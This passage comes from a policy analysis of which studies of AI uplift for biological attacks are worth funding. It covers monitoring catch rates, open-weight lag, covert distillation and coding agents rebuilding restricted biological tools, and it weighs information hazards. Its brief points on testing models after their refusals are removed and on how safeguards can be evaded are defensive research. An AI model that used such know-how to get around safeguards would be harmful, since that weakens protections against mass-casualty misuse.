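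Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company did not say how many were worrying. These findings are of little use for estimating the attempt rate in GovAI's model, because the model covers small groups acting for no state or organisation.

Better counts of serious cases would help only alongside an estimate of how many the monitoring misses. If a company found ten in a year, the true number would be about 20 if its monitoring caught half of all serious cases, but about 200 if it caught 5%. A company could estimate the catch rate by having testers imitate suspicious users and counting how many its monitoring flagged. Anthropic has published no cost for its investigations, but a company that already monitors its models would pay little extra to publish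 such figures.

### How fast open-weight models catch up

Nobody can monitor an open-weight model once someone runs it on their own computer, so a leading company's safeguards are worth more the longer open-weight models take to match the company's own.

Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on either strengthening safeguards at leading companies or stockpiling masks. In this invented case, the safeguards prevent $2 million of expected harm for every month until an open-weight model catches up, which is equally likely to take three months or 18. The masks prevent $15 million of expected harm however long that takes.

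| Lag | Harm prevented by safeguards | Harm prevented by masks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6 million | $15 million | Masks |
| 18 months | $36 million | $15 million | Safeguards |
| Average | $21 million | $15 million | Safeguards |

Without more information, the funder should choose safeguards. If it learned that the lag was three months, it would switch to masks, which would prevent $9 million more harm than safeguards would. The chance of a three-month lag is one-half, so this information is worth $4.5 million.

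The older knowledge tests can still show when a weaker model reaches the level that a leading one reached earlier, even though they can't distinguish between leading models that all pass. Researchers would run the same tests on each new open-weight release and compare the dates when models reached the same score. They should test each release both before and after removing its refusals, because refusals can lower a capable model's score. Two models with the same VCT score might still not be equally helpful in a laboratory.

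A measured lag may not last, because some developers train their models on answers from another company's models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a covert distillation campaign by Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In Anthropic's research, models trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology. If that is right, blocking biology questions alone would not stop another developer from catching up. There is no public cost figure for a regular study of the lag, but the work would mostly consist of running existing tests.

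### Restricted tools and the data behind them

Chatbots are only one part of the concern. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, starts from a division that biosecurity specialists used to make between language models, which give novices access to knowledge, and specialised biological models, which let experts do more than they could before. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, weaken that division because someone without the skill to build a specialised tool might have an agent build or modify one.

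Some developers of biological tools publish only part of the method or data, either to protect their business or to limit misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with SecureBio to test how much protection this gives. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) describes the test, ReproBAIT, in which coding agents try to re-create published tools from limited information.

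A language model might pass such a test by repeating a published tool's code that it saw during training, without working anything out. Its success would then reveal little about tools whose code had never been public. *ReproBAIT* (2026) used AI to search the agents' records for signs of memorisation. It also used AI models to grade how complex various biological tools were, and people checked the grades.

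The results would help a developer decide how much to publish and a government decide whether to require restrictions. If agents could rebuild only simple tools, restrictions would make sense for the complex ones. If agents could rebuild nearly everything from a partial description, withholding details would slow legitimate scientists and give little protection. Money would then be better spent on later safeguards, such as screening DNA orders. The answer could change with each generation of agents, but repeating the test needs no laboratory or human participants.

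An attacker also needs data to train a rebuilt tool. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examines whether developers can make protein models safer by leaving certain data out of their training. Filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data.

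The choice of training data affects what biological models can do, but that alone does not make a particular dataset a bottleneck. Restricting a dataset achieves little if someone can restore the missing ability with a small amount of public data, but it could work well if restoring the ability takes thousands of new laboratory measurements. A useful study would remove one dataset at a time and measure how much other data and computing power it takes to recover the lost ability. Biological models are smaller and easier to train than leading language models, which should keep the cost down, though no cost estimate for such a study is public.

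A funder should test whether agents can do the engineering needed to rebuild a tool before studying which datasets are scarce, unless the decision is whether to publish a dataset, since publication can't be undone. Rebuilding takes both engineering and data, so a shortage of either would protect the tool. If agents fail at the engineering even when they have the data, learning which datasets are scarce would not change what a developer should publish now. If they succeed, data may be the main obstacle left, and the dataset study becomes worth more.

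### Asking forecasters first

A forecasting panel can make another study more useful. The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed did this for the Active Site trial. METR found it useful to have the predictions on record. Without them, many experts might have said afterwards that they had expected the result.

Most of the other studies lack this step. Nobody knows, for example, how much the annual risk would change if the average plan written with a model had 1.8 critical errors instead of 4.3, or if agents could rebuild half of the restricted tools. A panel could estimate those changes before anyone runs the studies. Its members may misjudge how much they would change their minds, but their estimates would still be more useful to a funder than an error count.

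A panel can also show that a study is not worth running. Suppose a panel costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of correctly showing that no likely result of a $1.9 million trial would change the decision. These figures are invented, apart from the cost of the trial. Cancelling the trial whenever the panel showed this would give an expected saving of $570,000, more than five times the cost of the panel. The saving would be smaller if the panel sometimes led the funder to cancel a useful trial.

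### The candidates compared

Few cost figures are public. METR's three figures cover two knowledge tests and the novice laboratory trial, so a funder comparing the other candidate studies would have to ask for their budgets. The durations in the table are for the examples discussed above.

| Study | Main unknown | Result that could change a decision | Public cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
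| Knowledge test | What a model knows | A pass on a test that leading models still fail | $0.4 million (VCT), $2.9 million (LAB-Bench) | Quick to rerun |
| Novices at a computer | How well beginners use a model's knowledge | Training greatly improves their results, or current safeguards fail to stop them | None | Two months for the written tasks |
| Reanalysis of trial records | Whether bad advice or poor technique caused failures | Most failures come from errors that newer models avoid | None | Not published |
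| Experts writing plans | Whether a model helps experts design an attack | A credible plan with no critical errors | None | 16 hours per person |
| Laboratory trial of novices | Whether beginners can do the physical work | At least 15% of the AI group completes the core tasks | $1.9 million | Eight weeks, plus long preparation |
| Laboratory trial of experts | How much a model adds to trained skill | Teams complete unfamiliar work only with AI | None | No published example |
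| Monitoring of real use | Who is trying, and how they avoid safeguards | Many serious cases, with a known catch rate | None | 30 days for one search |
| Open-weight lag | How long a company's safeguards matter | A lag short enough to favour general defences | None | Repeated with each release |
| Dataset study | Whether restricting data limits a tool | Public data cannot restore the lost ability | None | Not published |
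| Rebuilding restricted tools | Whether withholding details gives protection | Agents rebuild complex tools from partial descriptions | None | Not published |
| Forecasting panel | How far a result would change risk estimates | No likely result would change the decision | None | Three months between the two surveys |

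## How long does a result stay useful as models improve?

Many of these studies take months, and companies release new models in the meantime. METR counted four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. The formula for net value accounts for this with *k*, the share of a study's value that remains after its results age, but *k* still has no numerical estimate. Health economists have dealt with the same problem for medical treatments, which change far more slowly.

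### Time horizons in medicine

A clinical trial can improve treatment for everyone who later gets the disease, so its total value depends on how long the result stays relevant. Analysts usually pick a time horizon and count no benefits after it. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, reports that analysts have used horizons of 5 to 15 years, and advises subtracting the time it takes to run the study, report it and change clinical practice. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, a pilot for American cancer trials, used ten years and allowed for the wait for results. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, shortening the horizon to two years reduced the most that a further trial could be worth from between £37 million and £170 million to between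 £8 million and £36 million.

In *The Half-Life of Truth*, Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) objected that these horizons seemed arbitrary. They argued that analysts were using the horizons as a proxy for the changes that make a result obsolete, such as new treatments, prices and evidence, and should model those changes directly. When Philips and colleagues did this in a simplified example, the value of information for the whole decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of learning what current research could measure tended to decline.

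How long a treatment stays in use is partly an empirical question. Hoyle, in *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England*, fitted a statistical curve to 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007, and estimated a median lifetime of 46 years and a mean of 57. The oldest of these drugs launched 45 years ago, so the median is an extrapolation. Under Hoyle's assumptions, the total value of information about a drug is 21 times the value of that information for one year. A funder with that much time to use the answer can tolerate a trial that takes several years.

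### A half-life for results about AI

Suppose that a result loses half its value for decisions in every period of length *h*, its half-life. If it arrives after a delay *t*, the share of its value left is

$$k = 2^{-t/h}$$

The same curve also describes the expected value of a result that stays fully useful until a new model makes it worthless, if the chance of that happening is the same every month. A half-life of twelve months corresponds to a chance of about 5.6% a month.

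The Active Site trial began on June 26, 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper February 18, 2026, almost eight months later. If the value of the result halved every twelve months, 63% of it would have been left by then, or 40% if it halved every six months.

A result also keeps losing value after it arrives. Adding up everything it is worth from the start, as a multiple of its initial yearly value and with *h* in years, gives

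$$\int_0^{\infty} 2^{-t/h}\,dt = \frac{h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,h$$

With a twelve-month half-life, the total is about 1.4 times the yearly value, compared with 21 times for drugs. Hoyle's figure probably includes discounting, which gives less weight to later years, but that explains little of the difference because discounting at 3.5% a year would only lower the AI figure from 1.44 to 1.37.

| Half-life | Share left after eight months | Total value if available at once | Total value after eight months |
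|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% | 0.7 years' worth | 0.3 years' worth |
| 12 months | 63% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 24 months | 79% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 91% | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Shortening the half-life from twelve months to six cuts the last column by more than two-thirds, because the result loses more of its value before it arrives and stays useful for less time afterwards.

Nobody has measured how long results about AI and biology stay useful. A single model's score probably stays useful for about six to twelve months, given that Claude went from below expert level in virology to comfortably above it within a year. But a result's usefulness depends on the decision it informs, so a result can outlast the model if newer models would lead to the same choice.

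Ageing alone does not make a repeat of the Active Site trial a bad investment. The repeat's EVSI for one year's decision is $160 million. If it also took eight months, its total value would be about $145 million with a twelve-month half-life and $46 million with a six-month half-life. The pessimistic EVSI of $16 million would fall to $4.6 million with a six-month half-life, still more than the $1.9 million cost. If the government also had only a 30% chance of heeding the result, the expected value would be $1.4 million, less than the cost.

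By comparison, one more month of delay in the $145 million case would lose about $8 million, over four times what the trial cost. Nearly six of the eight months came after the last laboratory session, while the team analysed the data and wrote the paper. Some companies may have learned the result well before February, though, because one of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body that leading AI companies set up, and it had a representative on the advisory board. A funder could make early briefings of this kind a condition of the grant.

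### Reassuring results age faster

Rule-out evidence should lose value faster than rule-in evidence, so a single half-life for both is too simple. If novices succeed with a 2026 model, they will probably succeed with a 2028 model too, unless safeguards stop them, because new models are rarely less capable than old ones. Failure with the 2026 model doesn't show that novices will also fail with its successors.

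Suppose, with invented figures, that new models have a 50% chance of turning a low risk into a high one over any twelve months, and that once the risk is high, it stays high. A government that puts the probability of high risk at 60% is running the example programme. It commissions the rule-out study described earlier, which raises no alarm. The probability falls to 11%, and the government stops the programme. As new models appear, the probability rises again, and after about eight months it passes 44%, the point at which the government should restart. If the study took eight months to report, the government would have no good reason to stop the programme.

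The same drift can make new research more valuable. A government that starts at 20% would reach 44% in about six months without any new evidence. Its EVPI would grow from $500 million to about $1.1 billion a year, because a fairly clear choice would have become a close one. Philips and colleagues found the same pattern, in which the value of the whole decision rises while the value of existing measurements falls.

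All the value of repeating the Active Site trial comes from high results, so the half-life formula may understate how long that value lasts. But if novices could do this work with AI, other studies would probably show this within a year or two, and the repeat would then contribute less.

### Why the novices failed

How long the Active Site result stays useful depends on why most novices failed. If they were clumsy in the laboratory, better models would change little and the result might hold for years, but if the models gave them bad advice, the result will be out of date once the advice improves.

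The November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, helps separate the two explanations. It lowered the count of people in the AI group who reached the hands-on step of the DNA task with a workable plan from 56 to 29. Another 31 had asked for materials, but in their last attempt 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA and four used the wrong method. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people. The 2025 models also did much worse with badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask.

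This is fairly strong evidence that bad advice caused part of the null result. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Their argument deserves serious attention but adds little independent support, since it also comes from SecureBio and Mak worked on both analyses. Skill clearly still mattered in the trial, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

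The new counts allow a rough forecast for newer models. If all 60 people who asked for materials had had a workable plan and had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. A third of those 12 completed all three core tasks. At that rate, 25 successes would lead to about eight completions, or 11% of the AI group. On the forecasters' answers, that result would put the annual outbreak risk at about 0.4%, still below the example programme's threshold, so fixing this one kind of mistake would not change the government's decision. The true figure could be higher if newer models also help with the other tasks, or lower if the people who chose wrongly were also less skilled with their hands.

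Rodriguez and colleagues published more than 14 months after the last session, when the trial's models were obsolete but its records were still useful. A funder could use those records again by asking each new model the participants' original questions to see whether the advice has improved. This test would cost little to run at every release. It cannot show how a participant would have reacted to a better answer, or whether they could have carried it out, so it updates only the part of the trial that concerns advice.

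AI is also making this sort of reuse easier. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model work through 4,452 sets of data and code published with economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices and developed new extensions of 923. Handwritten notebooks and rambling conversations are harder to work with than economists' data files, but it would be surprising if none of this ability carried over.

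### What lasts

A trial of an obsolete model can still produce useful measurements. The internet-only group's success rates reflect what people can do without a model, and people's manual skills won't change much in five years. The 41% success rate among people with a workable plan should remain useful for similar reasons. However, "the internet alone" is becoming an artificial condition. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines to create it, and future participants will have more practice with chatbots. The baseline will remain a good measure of what people can do unaided, even as fewer of them work that way.

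Suppose half of a trial's initial yearly value comes from a model's score, with a half-life of six months, and half from a human baseline, with a half-life of five years. If the trial takes eight months to report, the baseline supplies about 96% of the total value. These half-lives are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A funder should be willing to pay for a larger control group even when the models being tested are about to be replaced.

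The link between test scores and laboratory success could also outlast any one model, but a single trial can't establish it. The Active Site trial compared people using models of about the same strength. A second trial with much better models would show how much laboratory success rises when test scores rise. Researchers could then use test scores alone to estimate the danger from later models. The link might not hold if the form of help changed, for example if a model could watch someone work and correct them as they went.

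Repeated trials would also show how fast results are changing. A regulator who knows that novices' success has been doubling every year can plan for next year, which a single figure from last year wouldn't allow. Knowing the trend would be a reason to repeat trials less often, but not to stop them, because trends end.

The risk estimates that Parry and colleagues collected from forecasters are also durable, because each is for a given success rate, not a particular model. If novices reach a 25% success rate in 2028, the estimate for 25% will still be a useful starting point, unless defences have changed a lot.

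Some of the most durable results have nothing to do with AI. In the earlier example, knowing how well the programme works was worth $400 million a year, and knowing the attackers' success rate was worth $125 million. Suppose both answers arrive after eight months, but the first has a half-life of five years and the second has a half-life of twelve months. The first lasts longer because new AI models don't make masks less effective. The total values are then about $2.6 billion and $114 million, so the ratio between them rises from about three to 23.

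### Designing trials that age slowly

A careful study can easily end up testing an old model, as medical research on chatbots shows. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. The average time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication grew from about four months to 18. For the median randomised trial it was 21 months, which at a twelve-month half-life would leave 30% of the result's value.

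Bin Tareaf and colleagues found little support for the idea that trials test older models because trials are slow. Among studies of model families that were still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other designs. The difference was that 62% of trials named a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. The comparison of current families included only 22 trials, so slowness may still have had some effect. Either way, it makes sense to choose the newest model when registering a trial and to design the trial so that the model can be replaced.

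The Active Site trial gave participants GPT-5 six weeks after the start and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, too late for either to affect the results much. When a trial switches models, researchers cannot tell exactly which one helped, but they can measure how much help someone gets from using the best current model, which is usually what a government wants to know.

Reporting also affects how badly people misuse an old result. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited research that tested language models and estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the tests took place. If a paper omits this date, readers may not realise that the result is out of date. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by putting "Mid-2025" in their title.

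METR proposes a trial every six months, and extra money could go toward running trials more often or reporting results faster. With a twelve-month half-life and an eight-month delay, the latest result would always be between eight and 14 months old and would keep 53% of its value on average. Running a trial every three months would raise the average to 58%, while keeping the six-month interval but reporting after three months would raise it to 71%. The money is therefore better spent on faster reporting. One way to achieve this is METR's suggestion of a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as companies release models, because a permanent team would not have to set up its laboratory and train its graders each time. The team should still assign new recruits at random to work with or without AI, because a novice in 2027 may differ from one in 2025.

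### Waiting for evidence or acting now

Someone who has commissioned a study must still decide what to do until the results arrive. Chalkidou, Lord and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based decision making*, argue that a health service should limit a promising treatment to research settings if the value of keeping its options open makes up for what is lost by delay. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a similar rule for new technologies, with two thresholds. The decision-maker adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below the lower one, and gathers information if it is in between. The thresholds move closer together as uncertainty falls.

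Delay can remove much of a study's value. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example in which two years of research on a new treatment would save 435.5 years of healthy life through a better decision, but waiting for the research would lose 127.4, leaving a net gain of 308.1. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) compares studies of HIV self-testing in Malawi. A study of the programme's costs, which could report within a year, was worth 67,000 years of healthy life. A study of health outcomes was worth 12,000, and only if the programme ran while researchers collected the data.

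Whether the government should run the example programme while it waits for a study result depends on its starting belief. If it gives the high-risk case a 20% probability, it should leave the programme off, and waiting costs it nothing on average. At 60%, the programme has an expected gain of $700 million a year, so leaving it off for eight months would cost about $467 million, more than the $405 million the rule-out study is worth for one year's decision. The government should then run the programme during the study and stop the programme if the study raises no alarm.

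That works because the government can stop the programme. Suppose that starting it also required a one-off, unrecoverable payment. Waiting would save that payment in the 27% of cases where the study raises no alarm. The saving would outweigh the $467 million cost of delay only if the payment exceeded about $1.7 billion, assuming that after an alarm the programme would run long enough to repay it. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* makes the general point for medicine that when an approval is costly to reverse, a study that runs alongside it is worth less than one that comes first.

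A company's safeguards are mostly reversible, as Anthropic showed when it loosened Fable's biology filters within months. This favours adopting safeguards early and studying them in use. Starting early also helps because, as METR points out, classifiers take months to build. If a company waits for an eight-month trial to report and then spends six months building a classifier, the result will have 45% of its value left after those 14 months, assuming a twelve-month half-life. If the classifier is already built when the trial reports, 63% will be left. Early use also gives the company time to reduce how many harmless questions the classifier blocks. The drawback is that some companies will build safeguards they turn out not to need.

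Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so the case for waiting is much stronger. But eight months is a long time to hold back a product that competitors may overtake in six. A developer could instead base the release decision on quicker evidence, such as a planning exercise with trained biologists and a rerun of the 2025 trial's questions, and wait for a full laboratory trial only if those results were worrying.

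## When does a study create more danger than it removes?

A published result, like an open-weight model, can't be recalled. The formula for net value subtracts *H*, the expected harm from the information released, but none of the calculations so far has assigned *H* a value. If *H* is large enough, even a study that costs nothing and gets the right answer can leave the public worse off, which would be impossible if only one person were making decisions.

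### Why free information never hurts one person

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if every probability is correct for the evidence it uses. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the argument, Good imagined a person who must choose among several options and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the expected gain from option *j* when the observation has result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. Someone who looks first can pick the best option for each result, while someone who doesn't look must pick one option for all of them. Looking first can never give a lower total:

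$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \ge \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The invented rule-in study shows how this works when the government initially puts the probability of high risk at 20%. The figures are in millions of dollars for one year and are already weighted by the probability of each result.

| Choice | Gain from alarms | Gain from no-alarm results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always act | +190 | −1,290 | −1,100 |
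| Act only after an alarm | +190 | 0 | +190 |

Without the study, the government's best choice is never to act, which gains nothing. With the study, it can choose separately for each result and gain $190 million. If one option were best whatever the result, the government would gain the same amount with or without the study, so the study would still do no harm. Torsell finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

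The proof assumes that observing something doesn't change anything the options depend on. Reading a barometer, for example, doesn't change the weather. But attackers can read a published study of how much AI helps them, so publishing it may raise the risk it measures.

Good's theorem also requires definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as an official who will say only that the annual risk is between 0.1% and 1%. This matters because few people in this field can honestly be more precise. The attacker is still the bigger problem, because there would still be an attacker even if everyone's beliefs were precise.

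### What an attacker could learn

The definition in Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) covers risks from true information that has been released or might spread, so it includes a confidential file that someone might steal. A study of AI and biology can create such a hazard through its detailed content, the news that something is possible, or the tools and datasets that researchers build for it.

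Detailed content is the most obvious danger. Bostrom calls it a data hazard and gives the blueprint of a nuclear weapon as an example. In an AI trial, this would be a model's correct instructions for something dangerous, or the notes of a participant who succeeded. Success rates contain no such details. Zhang and colleagues published only aggregate results. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents do biological work on a computer, leaves out the prompt for its most sensitive task.

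News of a result can be dangerous even without details. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something can be done makes it more likely that someone else will try. Even discussing well-known facts can help an attacker by pointing to the promising methods among many possible ones. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI can outperform experts on some tests, and they acknowledge that this finding is a hazard of this type.

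A value-of-information analysis can create the same problem. If a funder publishes a ranking that shows which stage of an attack is the main obstacle, attackers can learn where to concentrate their effort. The funder can avoid most of this risk by publishing only the ranking of broad factors, such as intent and laboratory success, and keeping any breakdown of the laboratory stages private.

The tools and datasets made for a study are an easily overlooked source of danger because they don't appear in its findings. To measure what a model can do, researchers may need a version of it that never refuses, or a set of questions that covers the hard parts of dangerous work. Either could help an attacker who obtained it, even if the study found nothing alarming. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to each tool's level of risk, and argues that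 controlled access also lets developers oversee how people use the tools.

The hazard also depends on what the attacker already knows. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps people who can use a finding but could not discover it themselves. A state weapons programme may already know it, and a complete beginner may be unable to apply it. Many of the graduates in GovAI's estimates probably fall between the two, and better AI models would bring more people into that range.

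### Putting a figure on the harm

In the example, a release that raises the annual probability of the $1 trillion outbreak by one in 100,000 has an expected cost of $10 million a year. If the government runs the programme, which halves the chance of an outbreak, the expected cost is $5 million a year.

The rule-in study is worth $190 million, or $170 million after its $20 million cost. The release would cancel that value if it added 17 in 100,000 to the annual probability, about 6% of the government's initial estimate of 0.28%. If the government had only a 30% chance of acting on the result, an increase of 3.7 in 100,000 would be enough, because ignoring a study removes its benefit without reducing its harm.

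A study that can't change any decision is a net loss if it creates any hazard. The knowledge test that nearly every new model passes was worth nothing to the example government. If writing and circulating its questions added even one in ten million to the annual probability, the expected loss to the public would be $100,000 a year.

The harm also has a half-life, which may be much longer than the benefit's. Information stops adding to the danger once attackers would have had it anyway. The repeat of the Active Site trial was worth about $145 million in total, with a twelve-month half-life and an eight-month wait. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing it added $10 million a year of expected harm at first. If that harm halved every two years, it would total $29 million. If it halved every ten years, it would total $144 million, and the trial would no longer be worth its $1.9 million cost.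 A trial that uses harmless tasks and reports success rates should do far less harm, but the example shows why a funder can't just compare the first year's benefit with the first year's harm.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and advise researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. If ten groups each decide that their own paper adds almost nothing to the other nine, all ten will publish, and together they may add a lot. A funder supporting one study should still subtract the extra harm from that study, but a funder setting a policy for all its grants should estimate the harm from everything that would be published under the policy.

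### Alarming results are both useful and hazardous

In most of the examples, a study is worth funding because of the alarming results it could produce. Those results would also encourage attackers most, and the records behind them are the most likely to contain something that works. A finding that novices fail even with AI would help attackers little and might deter some.

Nobody knows which result a study will produce when they decide whether to fund it, so the harm has to be an average over the possible results:

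$$H = \sum_y P(y)\,H(y)$$

Here *P*(*y*) is the probability of result *y*, and *H*(*y*) is the expected harm from releasing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing the three possible results of the repeat trial would add nothing, 2 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000 to the annual probability of an outbreak. The government would run the programme after either high result, which would halve the harm.

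| AI group's success | Assumed probability | Yearly harm if released | Contribution to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | 8% | $10 million | $0.8 million |
| 50% | 2% | $50 million | $1.0 million |

The expected harm is $1.8 million a year, compared with an EVSI of $160 million. A reviewer who considered only the worst result would estimate the harm at $50 million, and one who considered only the most likely result would estimate it at zero.

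If the trial found a 50% success rate, the government would gain $4.0 billion a year by acting on it, which is 80 times the harm from publishing it. So if publication were the only way to inform the government, the most hazardous result would also be the one most worth publishing. But researchers can usually brief officials and companies privately, and then public release is justified only if the benefit it adds to the briefing outweighs its harm.

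### Openness and restriction

Publication is more useful than its critics tend to acknowledge, partly because outsiders find mistakes. Lewis and colleagues describe the 2013 discovery of an apparently new toxin. The researchers said that existing antitoxins did not work against it, and they withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from attackers, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their tests contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated.

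Defenders also need information quickly in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers a proposal to restrict the biological data most useful for training dangerous AI models, and suggests that the restrictions might have covered much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus. AI companies may also have commercial reasons to keep their test results secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a result to protect the public or to protect a product.

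The first argument for restriction is that there are few defences against biological threats. Shevlane and Dafoe compare biology with computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. But some viruses still have no vaccine, so publishing a way to make such a virus more dangerous may give defenders nothing they can use in time.

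Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. They also point out that publishing even an easily discovered fact can be dangerous if many would-be attackers are too unsophisticated to discover it themselves. One of the milder precautions they mention is to rely on jargon and on the practical knowledge that papers leave out. That precaution looks weaker now than it did in 2018, because a chatbot can explain the jargon and coding agents may be able to rebuild a tool whose developers published only part of the method.

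Both sides are right about different kinds of evidence. A company can repair a fault in its safeguards, so researchers should report it privately and publish once it is fixed, as computer security researchers do. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed the weakness that SecureBio had found, so an account of it now gives attackers very little. But nobody can issue a fix for new knowledge about making a pathogen more dangerous. The success rates from a trial are closer to the safeguard fault, since they can lead to better defences and contain no instructions.

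### What precautions cost

Precautions reduce the harm from a study but usually make the study less useful. The next table applies four precautions, one at a time, to the invented rule-in study. Their assumed effects are also invented. The last column shows how large an increase in annual outbreak probability each precaution would have to prevent to be worth its cost, with each increase of one in 100,000 valued at $10 million.

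| Precaution | Assumed effect | Value lost | Increase it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless substitute tasks | The study detects 60% of high-risk cases instead of 70% | $50 million | 5 in 100,000 |
| Three-month review before release | The result ages, with a twelve-month half-life | $30 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| Private briefing instead of publication | The chance of being heeded falls from 90% to 60% | $57 million | 5.7 in 100,000 |
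| No outside access to the data | False alarms stay at 10% instead of falling to 5% | $80 million | 8 in 100,000 |

These increases are between about 1% and 3% of the government's initial estimate of the risk. A table of success rates seems very unlikely to raise the total risk of a catastrophic outbreak by that much, but working instructions for something previously out of reach might. The value lost is large because the decision is large, so for a study that informs a smaller decision, a precaution would be worthwhile at a much lower level of hazard.

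Harmless substitute tasks are often the only legal choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who test AI help with real weapons work, or publish the results, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. However, people can dispute what a substitute task shows. If the Active Site trial had found a high success rate, a sceptic could have dismissed it because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and made some tasks simpler than the real work. Harmless tasks also make the records safer to share. Rodriguez and colleagues could reanalyse the novices' notebooks and conversations with far less risk than if the work had been dangerous.

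The Active Site trial included a review before release from the start. The Frontier Model Forum's project announcement, *Latest from the FMF*, said that independent experts in biosafety and national security would decide whether and when to release the results. The board that later authorised publication also included virology specialists and a representative from each of two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design, and nothing suggests that either tried to influence publication. Still, the Frontier Model Forum is the industry body for leading AI companies, and it took part in the decision to release a finding about those companies' models. Because the finding was mostly reassuring, nobody knows how the board would have handled an alarming one.

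Announcing a study makes its results harder to hide. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Suppose reviewers released every no-alarm result from the rule-in study and withheld every alarm. Anyone who knew the study had finished could infer an alarm from the silence, and would put the probability of high risk at 64%. If the reviewers also withheld a random half of the no-alarm results, someone who saw no result would put that probability at only 28%. The government could still get every result in private, but other researchers would also lose half of the no-alarm results.

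Restricting access to test questions seems a better trade-off. The Frontier Model Forum says the 322 questions of SecureBio's virology test are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Developers can evidently still use such tests, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on 107 questions from the July 2026 version and on 100 from a related test about human pathogens. Restriction also helps keep the questions out of models' training data, where they would inflate later scores. The main drawback is that most readers of a score can't check whether the questions are sound. The Forum also funded a collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and held it back for an information hazard review. A collection like this deserves more caution than a score because it could show an attacker which topics defenders consider most important.

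### Deciding before there is a result

By the time a paper is ready to publish, restricting it may no longer work. In 2011, two laboratories reported experiments on how bird flu might become contagious between people. A US advisory board recommended withholding the key details, but Michael Imperiale, one of its original members, told a National Academies workshop that the journals, the researchers and the National Institutes of Health did not follow the advice. The dispute also made the work famous. Imperiale argued for making such decisions much earlier. For a funder, that means before awarding the grant, when it can still change the tasks or decline the study.

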